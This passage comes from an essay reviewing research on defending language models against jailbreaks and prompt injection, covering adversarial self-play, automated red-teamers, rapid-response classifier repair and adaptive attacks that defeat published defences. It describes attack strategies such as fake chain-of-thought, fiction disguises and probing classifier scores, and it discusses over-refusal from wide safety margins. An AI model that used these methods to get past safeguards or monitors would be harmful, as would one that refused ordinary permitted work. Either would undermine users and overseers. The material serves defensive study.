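This guarantee would cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet, which a list of known attacks cannot do. However, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. "Safe" also means only that the reward model gives the reply a passing score, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the reward model. The second step also assumes that the attacker can switch to any prompt. If the attacker used in training never tries a certain kind of prompt, the defender gets no training against it.

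The team trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. For models that had already had ordinary safety training, self-play cut attack success rates across 14 benchmarks by 95% in the best case. The attacks from self-play were 17.8% more varied than those from an attacker trained against a static defender. That attacker tended to settle on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, agree that the attacker and defender should learn at the same time but object to using one model for both. They argue that a model that writes harmful attacks on request is unsafe as a defender. They also reject the rule that one side's loss is always the other's gain. Under that rule, the attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal, and the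 defender learns little.

AdvGame trains two separate models, an attacker and a defender. The attacker wins if it disguises a harmful request so well that the defender helps, or makes a harmless request look so suspicious that the defender declines. A judge compares pairs of replies, because language models are better at choosing between two answers than at scoring one accurately. In tests on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the trained defenders resisted strong adaptive attacks (attacks that change in response to the defence) better than earlier defended models did. The attackers also worked against models they had not trained on.

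Google's evidence from a commercial model is more mixed. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes running adaptive attacks against successive versions of Gemini and training the model on the results. The training made Gemini harder to hijack, but adaptive attacks still succeeded. Some added defences that worked well against fixed attacks were much weaker against attackers that could adapt to them. Wallace and colleagues place the Gemini study among earlier work that relied on prompted attackers or trained attackers on narrow goals in few settings. A supporter of scaling could therefore blame the remaining failures on an attacker that was too limited, but the Gemini results alone can't show whether training against a larger one would have prevented them.

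### How GPT-5.6 performed

GPT-5.6 provides the first detailed test of the argument on a leading commercial model. OpenAI ran several tests on the model, some with GPT-Red as the attacker and some with human-written attacks.

The held-out tests used attacks from GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues trained on the weaker half of one set and tested on the stronger half. They also withheld a complete dataset from each area, such as web search, and left agentic coding, in which a model edits files and runs commands, out of the robustness training. GPT-5.6's resistance rose above 50% on all of these tests and reached 89% on the best, so what it learned carried over to unfamiliar tasks. But these attacks had already worked on some model, and a score only a little above 50% would mean that nearly half of them still worked on GPT-5.6.

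GPT-Red was also the attacker in a rerun of the indirect prompt injection challenge. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the original contest with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes that test AI. It drew 464 red-teamers and more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. Dziemian (2026) wrote in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that none of the models "came out clean". For the rerun, OpenAI let GPT-Red practise on each of its models from GPT-5.3 onwards. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each release and was below 4% for GPT-5.6.

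This was a harder test than replaying old attacks, because GPT-Red could adapt to each new model. OpenAI also switched off the other protections its models have in real use, so the success rate is probably higher than an outsider would achieve with the same attacks. But The Decoder, a news site, pointed out that at a success rate of about 3.8%, many attacks still get through when somebody makes hundreds or thousands of attempts.

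The human attacks came from the original contest. When Wallace and colleagues replayed them, GPT-5.6 resisted every one, though one was first graded as a success by mistake. GPT-Red had no part in writing these attacks, so learning GPT-Red's habits can't explain the result. But the contestants wrote them in 2025 for older models, and nobody revised them after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded, which a determined attacker would do.

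The largest improvement came on fake chain-of-thought attacks, in which the planted text imitates the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered this class of attack, and OpenAI used its attacks for the test. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found the same weakness independently at about the same time, in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). Supporters of scaling have cases like this in mind, because the developer's attacker found a serious weakness that outsiders were also finding, and training then removed most of it.

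Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1 on six categories of direct injection, including fake chain-of-thought. GPT-Red produced the attacks for five categories. The sixth, Tensor Trust, came from an online game in which people attacked and defended prompts. GPT-5.6 did better on all six. GPT-5.1 is a reasonable baseline because it had some robustness training but had never been trained against a strong automated attacker. However, the models are several releases apart, and OpenAI changed many other things in between.

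The timing of the improvements also fits the argument. Wallace and colleagues say that OpenAI has trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2, although the company's announcement dates this from GPT-5.3. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI gives results for known prompt injections, which it does not attribute to GPT-Red:

| Share of known attacks resisted | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
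|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks through connected apps, such as email | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Attacks through search results and software functions | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | 91.0% |

General improvement in the models could explain part of this rise, but probably not all of it. Terra, a cheaper and less capable member of the GPT-5.6 family, resisted 94.6% of the attacks in the second row, more than Sol did. On the multi-turn jailbreak test, for which GPT-Red had provided much less training, Sol was about level with GPT-5.5.

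### Whether the attacker shares the defender's blind spots

GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 come from the same company and model line. If neither can generate a certain attack, GPT-Red will not use it and GPT-5.6 will not learn to resist it. Testing with GPT-Red would also miss this weakness, so GPT-5.6 would appear safer than it is.

GPT-Red's similarity to the defender may also help it attack, since a closely related model is well placed to write a convincing fake chain of thought. This is a reason to expect GPT-Red to be good at finding some attacks, but identifying the ones it misses requires attacks from another source.

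OpenAI scaled up the GPT-Red approach again for its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results against GPT-Red and on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company that ran the 2025 challenge. The benchmark contains 1,810 attacks selected from two 2026 rounds of Gray Swan's public arena. The figures below are attack success rates, so lower is better.

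| Test | Source of attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection, share of attempts | GPT-Red | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Indirect injection, share of attempts | GPT-Red | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Indirect injection, chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | Gray Swan's arena | 27.0% | 8.5% |

Astra did better on both indirect tests. Its failure rate against GPT-Red fell by a factor of 18, but on Gray Swan's benchmark the chance of a successful attack fell by a factor of only about three.

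Part of that difference comes from the measures, since one counts single attempts and the other counts sets of 15. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 27.0% chance over 15 attempts would correspond to about 2.1% per attempt, and 8.5% to about 0.6%:

1 − (1 − 0.270)^(1/15) ≈ 0.021

1 − (1 − 0.085)^(1/15) ≈ 0.006

On that assumption, failures on outside attacks fell by a factor of 3.5, which is still much less than 18.

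Real attempts are not independent, so the conversion is rough. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 99% by the hundredth. Some scenarios are evidently much harder to break than others, and repeated attempts mostly exploit the easy ones. The comparison is also less direct because Gray Swan tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on.

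Even with those qualifications, the results suggest that training against GPT-Red protects a model from other people's attacks, though considerably less than from GPT-Red's own. The objection about blind spots is therefore partly right, and Astra's 99.79% resistance to GPT-Red's indirect attacks is not a reliable estimate of its resistance to attackers in general.

OpenAI has begun to test for this problem. Half of the prompts in Astra's fixed jailbreak tests came from a held-out attacker that had not supplied any training data. Astra also did better than earlier models in multi-turn tests against other held-out attackers, which OpenAI describes as quite different from its training attackers. These attackers could adapt to Astra's replies, unlike the contestants whose old attacks OpenAI replayed on GPT-5.6. But they were still OpenAI's own attackers, so they may share some of the same gaps.

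### Whether robustness makes models less useful

A model can resist attacks by refusing too much. It can also avoid most prompt injections by doing its work badly, for example by ignoring useful information in the documents it reads. A lower attack success rate is therefore an improvement only if the model still completes its tasks and answers harmless questions.

The training methods try to prevent this trade of usefulness for robustness. OpenAI makes the defender's reward depend on finishing the user's task. Liu and colleagues give the attacker harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and let it win by provoking an unnecessary refusal. A defender that refused everything would then lose about as often as one that helped with everything. Paulus and colleagues use a similar rule and report that their Qwen model kept or improved its accuracy on ordinary tasks while becoming more robust.

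These rules protect only the behavior they measure. Liu and colleagues found that training on the game alone produced models that were safe and rarely refused harmless requests but could be worse at ordinary conversation. They corrected this by mixing in examples of good general replies. Wallace and colleagues similarly added ordinary tasks to the training of their attacker, GPT-Red, so that it would remain honest and able to follow instructions.

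OpenAI reports that robustness training did not affect any of GPT-5.6's normal capabilities, and that targeted over-refusal tests showed no sign that the model was resisting attacks by refusing legitimate requests. Its announcement doesn't give the scores, so readers can't judge how small a loss the tests would have detected. OpenAI also reports that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 did, and was less likely to refuse harmless ones or add needless warnings.

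The clearest drawback for ordinary users of GPT-5.6 came from safeguards other than adversarial training. OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter cyber protections can interfere with harmless work, and it lets users retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. Those protections include classifiers outside the main model, so the inconvenience is not evidence against adversarial training. But even if the model alone scores well on over-refusal, the whole product may block harmless requests more often than that score suggests.

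### Later models and other developers

More training has not made every later model more robust in every respect. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, OpenAI reports that jailbreak resistance had regressed (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). OpenAI responded by changing the point at which both models refuse high-risk requests, which Mowshowitz describes as a partial remedy. The case for GPT-Red was always weaker for jailbreaks, but the regression shows that robustness gained in one model doesn't automatically pass to the next.

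Independent results on prompt injection now cover several developers. Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which publishes safety tests of leading models, on December 1, 2026. The company also does private work for AI developers, but it pays for these public tests itself and keeps editorial control. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on prompt injection. Attackers compromised them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks, and Anthropic's models were close behind.

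About a year earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 had led its rivals on a Gray Swan benchmark even though attackers given ten attempts broke it 33.6% of the time. The two figures suggest that the best models have become much harder to hijack, and that OpenAI isn't the only company to have achieved this. They don't measure progress exactly, because the attacks and scenarios have changed since then.

Other models are still easy to attack. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time in the same tracker, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Models released in the same period differ so widely that resistance to prompt injection is unlikely to come from general progress alone. A developer's training and safeguards appear to make a large difference. However, the tracker can't isolate the effect of training against scaled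 attackers, because it compares finished models whose developers made many other choices.

Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, also warned at the launch that attackers are becoming more sophisticated. Some now use long passages that look like computer code, which models treat as genuine instructions.

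## The case for continuous search and rapid repair

New kinds of attack will keep appearing, and some will work even on models that have trained against the strongest attackers available. OpenAI says in the GPT-5.6 system card that some universal jailbreaks are likely to exist for any model, and that it aims to make discovering one take considerable time and effort. On this view, a developer should find the next jailbreak before outsiders do, repair it quickly, and make the one after that harder to find.

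The argument depends on how long each jailbreak stays usable. Suppose that outsiders need F days to find a working jailbreak after the last one has closed, and that the developer then needs D days to notice it and R days to repair it. The share of time during which the model is open to attack is

(D + R) ÷ (F + D + R)

If F is 60 days and D + R is 30, the model is open a third of the time. Cutting D + R to 3 days lowers the share to about 5%. If the search also becomes harder, so that F rises to 180 days, the share falls below 2%. The formula can't give a developer's true exposure, because real jailbreaks overlap and many people search at once, but it shows why advocates want jailbreaks to be both hard to find and quick to repair.

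A vulnerability that is open only briefly also does less damage when the harm takes many steps. OpenAI argues that severe harm requires a chain of successes and that its safeguards put barriers along the whole chain. An attacker who gets past the safeguards once may therefore find that the same method no longer works at the next step. This reasoning is weaker where a single answer is enough, because a repair can't take back information the user already has.

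Layered safeguards make it easier for a developer to stop jailbreaks. GPT-5.6 is trained to refuse harmful requests, fast classifiers pick out conversations about biology or hacking, and a slower reasoning model reads those conversations and blocks high-risk answers. A jailbreak has to get past every layer that applies, so the developer can stop it by repairing any one of them. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that they are less likely to fail together.

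### Learning from a handful of attacks

Peng and colleagues proposed this approach in *Rapid Response* (2024) as an alternative to looking for a defence that no attack can beat. Once a developer has seen one or a few examples of a new jailbreak, a language model writes many more attacks of the same kind, a step they call jailbreak proliferation. In the version that worked best, guard fine-tuning, the developer then trains a safeguard classifier on the enlarged set.

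Proliferation guards against the overfitting that small collections of attacks cause. If a classifier is trained on fifty different requests that all use the same disguise, such as a scene from a play, the disguise is the only thing the examples have in common.

Peng and colleagues tested the method on a benchmark they built for it. Guard fine-tuning substantially reduced the attack success rate, both on new examples of the jailbreaks used in training and on attacks that differed from them, with only a modest rise in refusals of harmless questions. The reduction on differing attacks matters more in practice, because an attacker whose jailbreak stops working will usually try altering it first.

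The benchmark gives the defender examples of the attack, however, whereas a real developer has to notice it first. Peng and colleagues list real-time jailbreak detection among the problems that need more research.

### Rapid response as part of a safety case

In May 2025 Anthropic applied the idea to a commercial release. Its *ASL-3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the protections the company requires for models that might help someone make weapons capable of mass casualties. The report is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to release.

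The report's plan has six parts: real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty (payments to outsiders who report flaws), threat intelligence and rapid response. Anthropic assessed how well rapid response works in the same chapter as its classifier tests, then judged whether the safeguards were sufficient overall. It expected the safeguards' effectiveness to change after release and planned to keep checking whether the report's main points still held.

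One universal jailbreak could refute the case if it rested on the classifiers alone, but with rapid response included, the case can survive a jailbreak, provided the company learns of it and closes it before anyone does serious harm. The case therefore depends heavily on the bounty, the monitoring and the threat intelligence, which supply the examples from which repairs start.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer way for Anthropic to find such examples. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should look, then gives a one-sentence reason. The check takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and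 writes only a few more tokens.

On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Its false-positive rate was 1%, which would mean 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations, so reviewers need the priority score. The 78% measures agreement with another model, so an attack that both missed would not lower it. A jailbreak that gets Claude to treat a request as innocent could also make its assessment wrong.

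Still, Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. The company has used the results to improve its other classifiers, a step from detection to repair that the 2024 benchmark did not include.

Those classifiers are well suited to quick retraining. Anthropic trains them on synthetic conversations generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed, so its engineers can produce new training data without waiting for real attacks. According to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, the first version cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later system that uses one-fortieth of the computation of a baseline classifier and refuses only 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack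 on the new system drew answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give.

Good test results make rapid repair harder, because when testers find nothing, the developer has nothing to repair. Ge and colleagues had this problem in 2023, when their attacker found too few successful attacks. Developers have responded by using far more computing power to search for attacks.

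### OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks

The 700,000 GPU-hours that OpenAI spent on GPT-5.6 are in units of Nvidia's A100, an older chip that serves as a common yardstick. One such chip would need 80 years to do the work, or about 970 of them could do it in a month. OpenAI names three families of method without saying how it divided the hours among them:

- Optimization-based search treats the attack as something to tune. In a typical version, a program changes part of the text, measures whether the target has moved closer to complying, and keeps the changes that help.
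- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model on its successes, as in GPT-Red.
- Test-time search leaves the attacker model as it is and spends the computing power on drafting, testing and revising attacks.

OpenAI then measured how much the best jailbreak would help a hacker. It used CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, and counted how many tasks an attacker could complete while getting past every safeguard over hundreds of interactions with software tools. Completing a task this way is harder than getting one forbidden reply, because a jailbreak can work at first and fail many steps later, or confuse the model so badly that its help is useless.

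| Condition | CyberGym tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol without the jailbreak | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, with blocking switched off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, against the first safeguards | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, after further repairs | 0% |

The jailbreak hardly weakened the model, as the small difference between the first two rows shows. Anyone who got the jailbreak past the safeguards would therefore have had nearly the full abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol. The first safeguards already stopped about 88% of the tasks that the jailbreak could otherwise complete. The remaining 10% was still serious because an attacker can choose which tasks to attempt and repeat whatever works.

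The final 0% shows that OpenAI closed the jailbreak it had found. It is weak evidence about other jailbreaks, because OpenAI chose the repairs after studying this one, and OpenAI itself qualifies the figure with the words "for this attack". The true success rate could also be above zero. If an attack succeeds on none of n independent tasks, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level, which is 1% for 300 tasks.

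A more informative test would restart the whole search on the repaired system and measure how much computing power it takes to find the next successful attack. OpenAI has not published that figure. UK AISI, the British government's institute for testing AI, found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its own testing.

Four private red-teaming organisations also searched for attacks, combining human experts with automated methods. They began on June 3, 2026 and continued for more than a month. As they tested, they could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations and see the classifiers' labels, which no outsider can do. OpenAI revised its safeguards as the reports came in, and says it had dealt with all the findings by launch. This access could help testers find jailbreaks before attackers do, because a tester who can see why an attack failed needs fewer guesses to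 improve it.

### Regression tests and the response team

A repair can also undo an earlier one. Software engineers guard against this with regression tests, which rerun old checks after every change. OpenAI's replay of old jailbreaks before releasing GPT-6 Astra was a regression test.

The biology results for GPT-5.6 show why continuous search is necessary. OpenAI wanted the model to refuse fewer harmless questions, and the share of benign biology prompts it handled without over-refusing rose from 91.7% for GPT-5.5 to 98.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the most severe prompts, however, the share of safe responses fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. The two changes may have separate causes, but any retraining that changes which requests a model refuses can make some old attacks work again.

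OpenAI runs a round-the-clock rapid-response program for new attacks found after release. It also promised to keep its automated red-teaming running throughout the deployment of GPT-5.6.

Astra needed stronger protection than earlier models because it was the first that OpenAI judged able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human guidance. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a nearly fivefold drop in failures, not counting the classifiers around the model. OpenAI doesn't say how closely the tests resemble the attacks used in Astra's training, so the figure may partly measure how well Astra resists attacks it was already trained against.

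OpenAI also applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers higher risk, and its monitors can examine several conversations from the same account together. A search for a jailbreak usually involves many failed attempts. If those attempts lead to closer scrutiny or a ban, the search takes more effort even when the model itself is no more resistant to jailbreaks.

A response team can sometimes act before it has a precise repair. Besides the cyber requests that Anthropic wants to block, its classifiers block a "safety margin" of less dangerous ones as a precaution. The company set a wider margin for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. Widening the margin may stop a new attack within hours, but it also blocks more of the ordinary work of programmers and security staff until the company can narrow it again.

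### Anvil, Anthropic's automated red-teamer

Anthropic's automated search is called Anvil. In October 2026, Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) reported that an automated system had let Anthropic meet a goal it had set for January 2027. The result matches one that Anthropic published for Anvil in November. The figures below come from a detailed account of that publication by the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi (智东西), *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026).

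Anthropic built Anvil because human testers were finding too little. In one bug bounty on its biosecurity classifiers, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of eight test questions and weaker ones for three others. Anthropic may also have only hours or days to test a model before release.

Anvil runs many independent copies of Claude in parallel against a target model and its classifiers. Researchers can suggest starting strategies, such as spreading a request over several turns or using another language. Each copy then adapts its messages to the target's replies. Anthropic's previous system could rewind a conversation and try again, but it lacked Anvil's tools for probing the classifiers' scores and exploring more complicated strategies. With similar budgets, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while the older system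 completed 75.

For biosecurity, Anthropic gave Anvil the same eight questions as the bounty hunters and tested it against three generations of classifiers, for a total of 24 combinations. Anvil found a more severe jailbreak than the human testers in 23 and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours to find jailbreaks that gave substantial harmful information. The 24 combinations are not independent, since each question appears three times, but the result is too lopsided for that to change the conclusion.

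The human testers still found strategies that Anvil missed. Anthropic sampled attacks from both and had Claude group them into 54 strategies. Humans and Anvil shared 30 of these, while 18 were used only by humans and 6 only by Anvil, so Anvil reproduced fewer than two-thirds of the 48 human strategies in the samples. But Anvil got better average results on 21 of the 30 shared strategies, and its unique strategies had a median score of 0.65, against 0.38 for the unique human ones. A developer that dropped its human testers would find more severe jailbreaks but a narrower range of them.

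The cybersecurity tests were harder for the attacker, because the target had to complete an entire hacking task in a simulated environment without triggering a classifier. Outside experts tried 22 of 24 combinations of task and model and reported success in 11. Anthropic accepted only two of these, because in the other nine the experts had used a helper model with weaker safeguards, or none, to write or run some of the attack code. Anvil succeeded in all 24 under the strict rule, and its first successes took between half an hour and three and a half hours.

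The strict rule makes sense for testing a safeguard because it shows what the protected model will do by itself. But real attackers can also use helper models, and the nine rejected attacks might have worked outside the laboratory. The comparison therefore understates how dangerous the experts were.

The same tests offer some of the best evidence that safeguards make attacks take more work. Most tasks took Anvil between 100 and 1,000 messages with safeguards off and between 1,000 and 10,000 with them on. For some tasks, the number of messages rose as much as 28-fold. On the hardest benchmark, Anvil needed about 2,800 messages per task to get a protected Claude Opus 5 to complete it, a number that a program can send far more easily than a person can.

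Anvil's searches are also recognisable. More than 84% of its sessions included at least five attempts in a row to find wording that a classifier would let through. A monitor that checks each message separately would miss this pattern, but one that tracks an account over time could detect it and stop the search early.

Outsiders can't easily copy Anvil by using the public version of Claude. When Anthropic switched on the safeguards on the attacking Claude model, the safeguards blocked 97% of the red-teaming sessions, 85% of them at the first request. Anthropic can switch them off for its own tests, which gives it a head start. How long that lead will last is less certain, because Anvil succeeds more often when it runs on a stronger model, and outsiders can run open-weight models without any safeguards.

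### From findings to stronger safeguards

Anthropic has published the most detail about repairs in a third area, the protection of Claude's hidden reasoning. Competitors who extract this reasoning can train their own models on it. These leaks are less dangerous than help with weapons but easier to measure, because a grader can compare the leaked text with the original.

Anvil produced its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200, or 235 times as many. That ratio compares only the first success on each side, so luck could have changed it considerably. Anvil's success on at least 38 of 76 target tasks within about 102,200 requests is stronger evidence of its efficiency. Both sides' worst leaks were about equally severe, so Anvil's advantage was in speed and coverage.

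The company then used Anvil to compare new versions of its classifiers. A full evaluation took about a day, which is slow for engineers who want to try several repairs. Zhidongxi describes a three-hour test that ranks the versions in the same order as the full evaluation. It uses 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. To check progress, Anthropic replayed fixed attacks, let Anvil adapt to each version, and measured how often extraction succeeded in real traffic.

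| Test | Model | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that the classifier missed | Not specified | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed before half its sessions succeeded | Claude Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests Anvil needed before half its sessions succeeded | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Successful extraction in real traffic | Claude Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Successful extraction in real traffic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

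The first two tests measured the same programme of repairs but gave very different results. Misses on the fixed attacks fell almost 80-fold, while an attacker that could adapt needed roughly three times as many requests against the new classifiers. The second result is the better guide to how much harder it is to find the next successful attack.

The figures from real traffic matter most, because they come from people who want the model's reasoning for their own purposes. These figures also improved, but Anthropic made other changes during the same period and does not credit Anvil with the whole improvement. Reuters' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* describes several of those changes, including blocks on proxy networks and repeated probing, and bans on tens of thousands of accounts. Anthropic told Reuters that the amount of reasoning extracted had fallen by a factor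 of 10 to 100, with fewer than 0.1% false positives.

In this work Anvil found the weaknesses and measured the repairs, while researchers still had to improve the classifiers. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) proposes giving that part of the job to an AI agent too. In its experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol spent 12 hours writing training data to restore refusals that somebody had removed from a small open model. The agent could check its progress on 338 questions any number of times, but it was tested on another 337 held-out questions only after choosing its final version.

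### Deciding which jailbreak to repair first

Continuous search produces more reports than a team can treat as emergencies. Some jailbreaks yield facts that are already in textbooks, and others turn a model into a capable hacker. When it brought Claude Fable 5 back into general use in mid-2026, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four questions:

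- Capability gain: how far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
- Breadth: how many different targets and kinds of attack does it work on?
- Ease of weaponization: how much effort and skill with language models does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- Discoverability: how easily could a criminal get hold of the technique?

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level. A jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 whatever its other scores would have been. One that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth but can still rank high overall if the help it gives is dangerous enough.

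A jailbreak's capability gain depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a widespread software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover Log4Shell that month would have been severe, because no other tool could have found it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects the flaw. A repair team can therefore lower the priority of some old reports without fixing the jailbreaks they describe.

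Reviewers may raise the provisional level but not lower it. They might raise it because no repair will be available soon, for example when the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model that will take a long time to change, or because the jailbreak is more dangerous in combination with other open findings. Both reasons fit the case for rapid repair, since the harm from a jailbreak depends on how long it stays open and what else is open at the same time.

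The draft sets no repair deadlines at any level. Its first purpose is to give developers and governments a common way to describe a jailbreak. OpenAI is also working with other companies on a shared rating system. Outsiders can submit possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

Automated attackers may make the discoverability score hard to set. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero, which makes sense when specialists do the searching. But Anvil found in a day or two what bounty hunters had failed to find in seven weeks. If criminals get comparable systems, reviewers will need to base the score on how long a machine would take to find the technique.

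## The case that attackers keep the advantage

People who expect attackers to keep the advantage argue that the defender has to move first. The defender commits to a particular version of a system by releasing it, and the attacker then picks an attack.

An invented example shows how much it can matter whether the attacker or the developer chooses first. Suppose a developer can run only one of two filters. One catches requests disguised as fiction, and the other catches fake messages from an administrator. Each misses 1% of the attacks it is built to catch and 60% of the other kind. If the attacker had to choose first, the developer would pick the matching filter, and the attack would succeed 1% of the time. When the developer has to choose first, the attacker uses the kind of attack the filter wasn't built for and succeeds 60% of the time.

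If s(d, a) is the success rate of attack a against defence d, the general rule is

min over d of [max over a of s(d, a)] ≥ max over a of [min over d of s(d, a)]

The left side is the result when the attacker moves second, and the right side is the result when the defender does. Moving second therefore never hurts the attacker. The two sides are equal at the kind of equilibrium Liu and colleagues describe, but real training is unlikely to reach it exactly.

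A richer developer could run both filters, but the attacker can then keep looking for new disguises, because there are far too many possible conversations to cover with examples. People who hold this view can accept that training on millions of attacks protects a model against those attacks and similar ones, but they doubt that it protects against somebody who is deliberately looking for something different.

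### Twelve defences that had looked strong

Much of the evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections with attacks adapted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded in more than 90% of test cases against most of the defences.

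| Type of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters that look for attacks | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the other |
| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 2 | Every case for one, 95% for the other |

The last figure in the table shows the advantage an attacker gains by moving second. The automated attacker beat that defence, called MELON, 76% of the time without knowing how it worked, and 95% of the time once the researchers had described it to the attacker in full.

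Nasr and colleagues blame the earlier results on weak tests. Some developers had replayed fixed sets of old attacks, and others had used general-purpose automated attacks that had small computing budgets and weren't adapted to the defence. On a standard benchmark, fixed attacks succeeded only 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, while an adaptive attacker succeeded 96% of the time.

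Jain, Hartmann and Li's *Adaptive Adversaries* isolates the effect of adaptation. In its 21 scenarios, an attacker model reads each reply and changes its approach, while the defender has no memory of earlier rounds. The attacker's first message succeeded 0 to 1% of the time, so a test limited to first messages would have made almost any defender look safe.

The 2025 study also included an online competition with more than 500 participants, who broke every defence the organisers gave them. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated attacker succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every case. This compares one program with a crowd, and a single participant would probably have done much worse than the group.

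Nasr and colleagues borrow their standard from computer security, where a defence counts as robust only if the strongest attackers can't reliably break it even when they know its design. By that standard, stopping many attacks doesn't prove that a defence works, because a single reliable attack would show that it doesn't. The team therefore assumed attackers have plenty of computing power and did not measure how hard each defence was to break. A defence that delays an attacker by a day fails this test, though a developer who can make repairs within hours might still find it useful.

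### Human attackers in 2024, and machines since

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, an earlier study, found an even wider gap between human and automated attacks. Researchers at Scale AI, a company that does red-teaming for AI developers, hired experienced testers to attack four defended language models. Up to three testers tried each of 240 harmful requests. They worked separately, for at most 30 minutes each, with only an ordinary chat window. The researchers also ran six automated attacks, two of which needed access to a model's internal workings.

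On three of the defences, people's success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of all six automated attacks combined. On the fourth, Cygnet, people succeeded with 70.4% of the requests, although its developers had reported that every automated attack they tried failed. Successful jailbreaks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, depending on the defence. The researchers published 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 prompts, or about five per conversation.

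A developer who relied on scores from the automated attacks would also have chosen the defence that was weaker against people. Cygnet resisted the automated attacks better than a rival defence did, but people broke Cygnet more often.

The size of the gap is weaker evidence of human skill than it seems. The automated attacks made each attempt in a single message, while people could continue the conversation, and more than 90% of the human testers' successful jailbreaks of the 240 requests took more than one turn. The researchers left out Crescendo, an automated multi-turn attack, because its code wasn't available. They urge caution in comparing the two sets of results.

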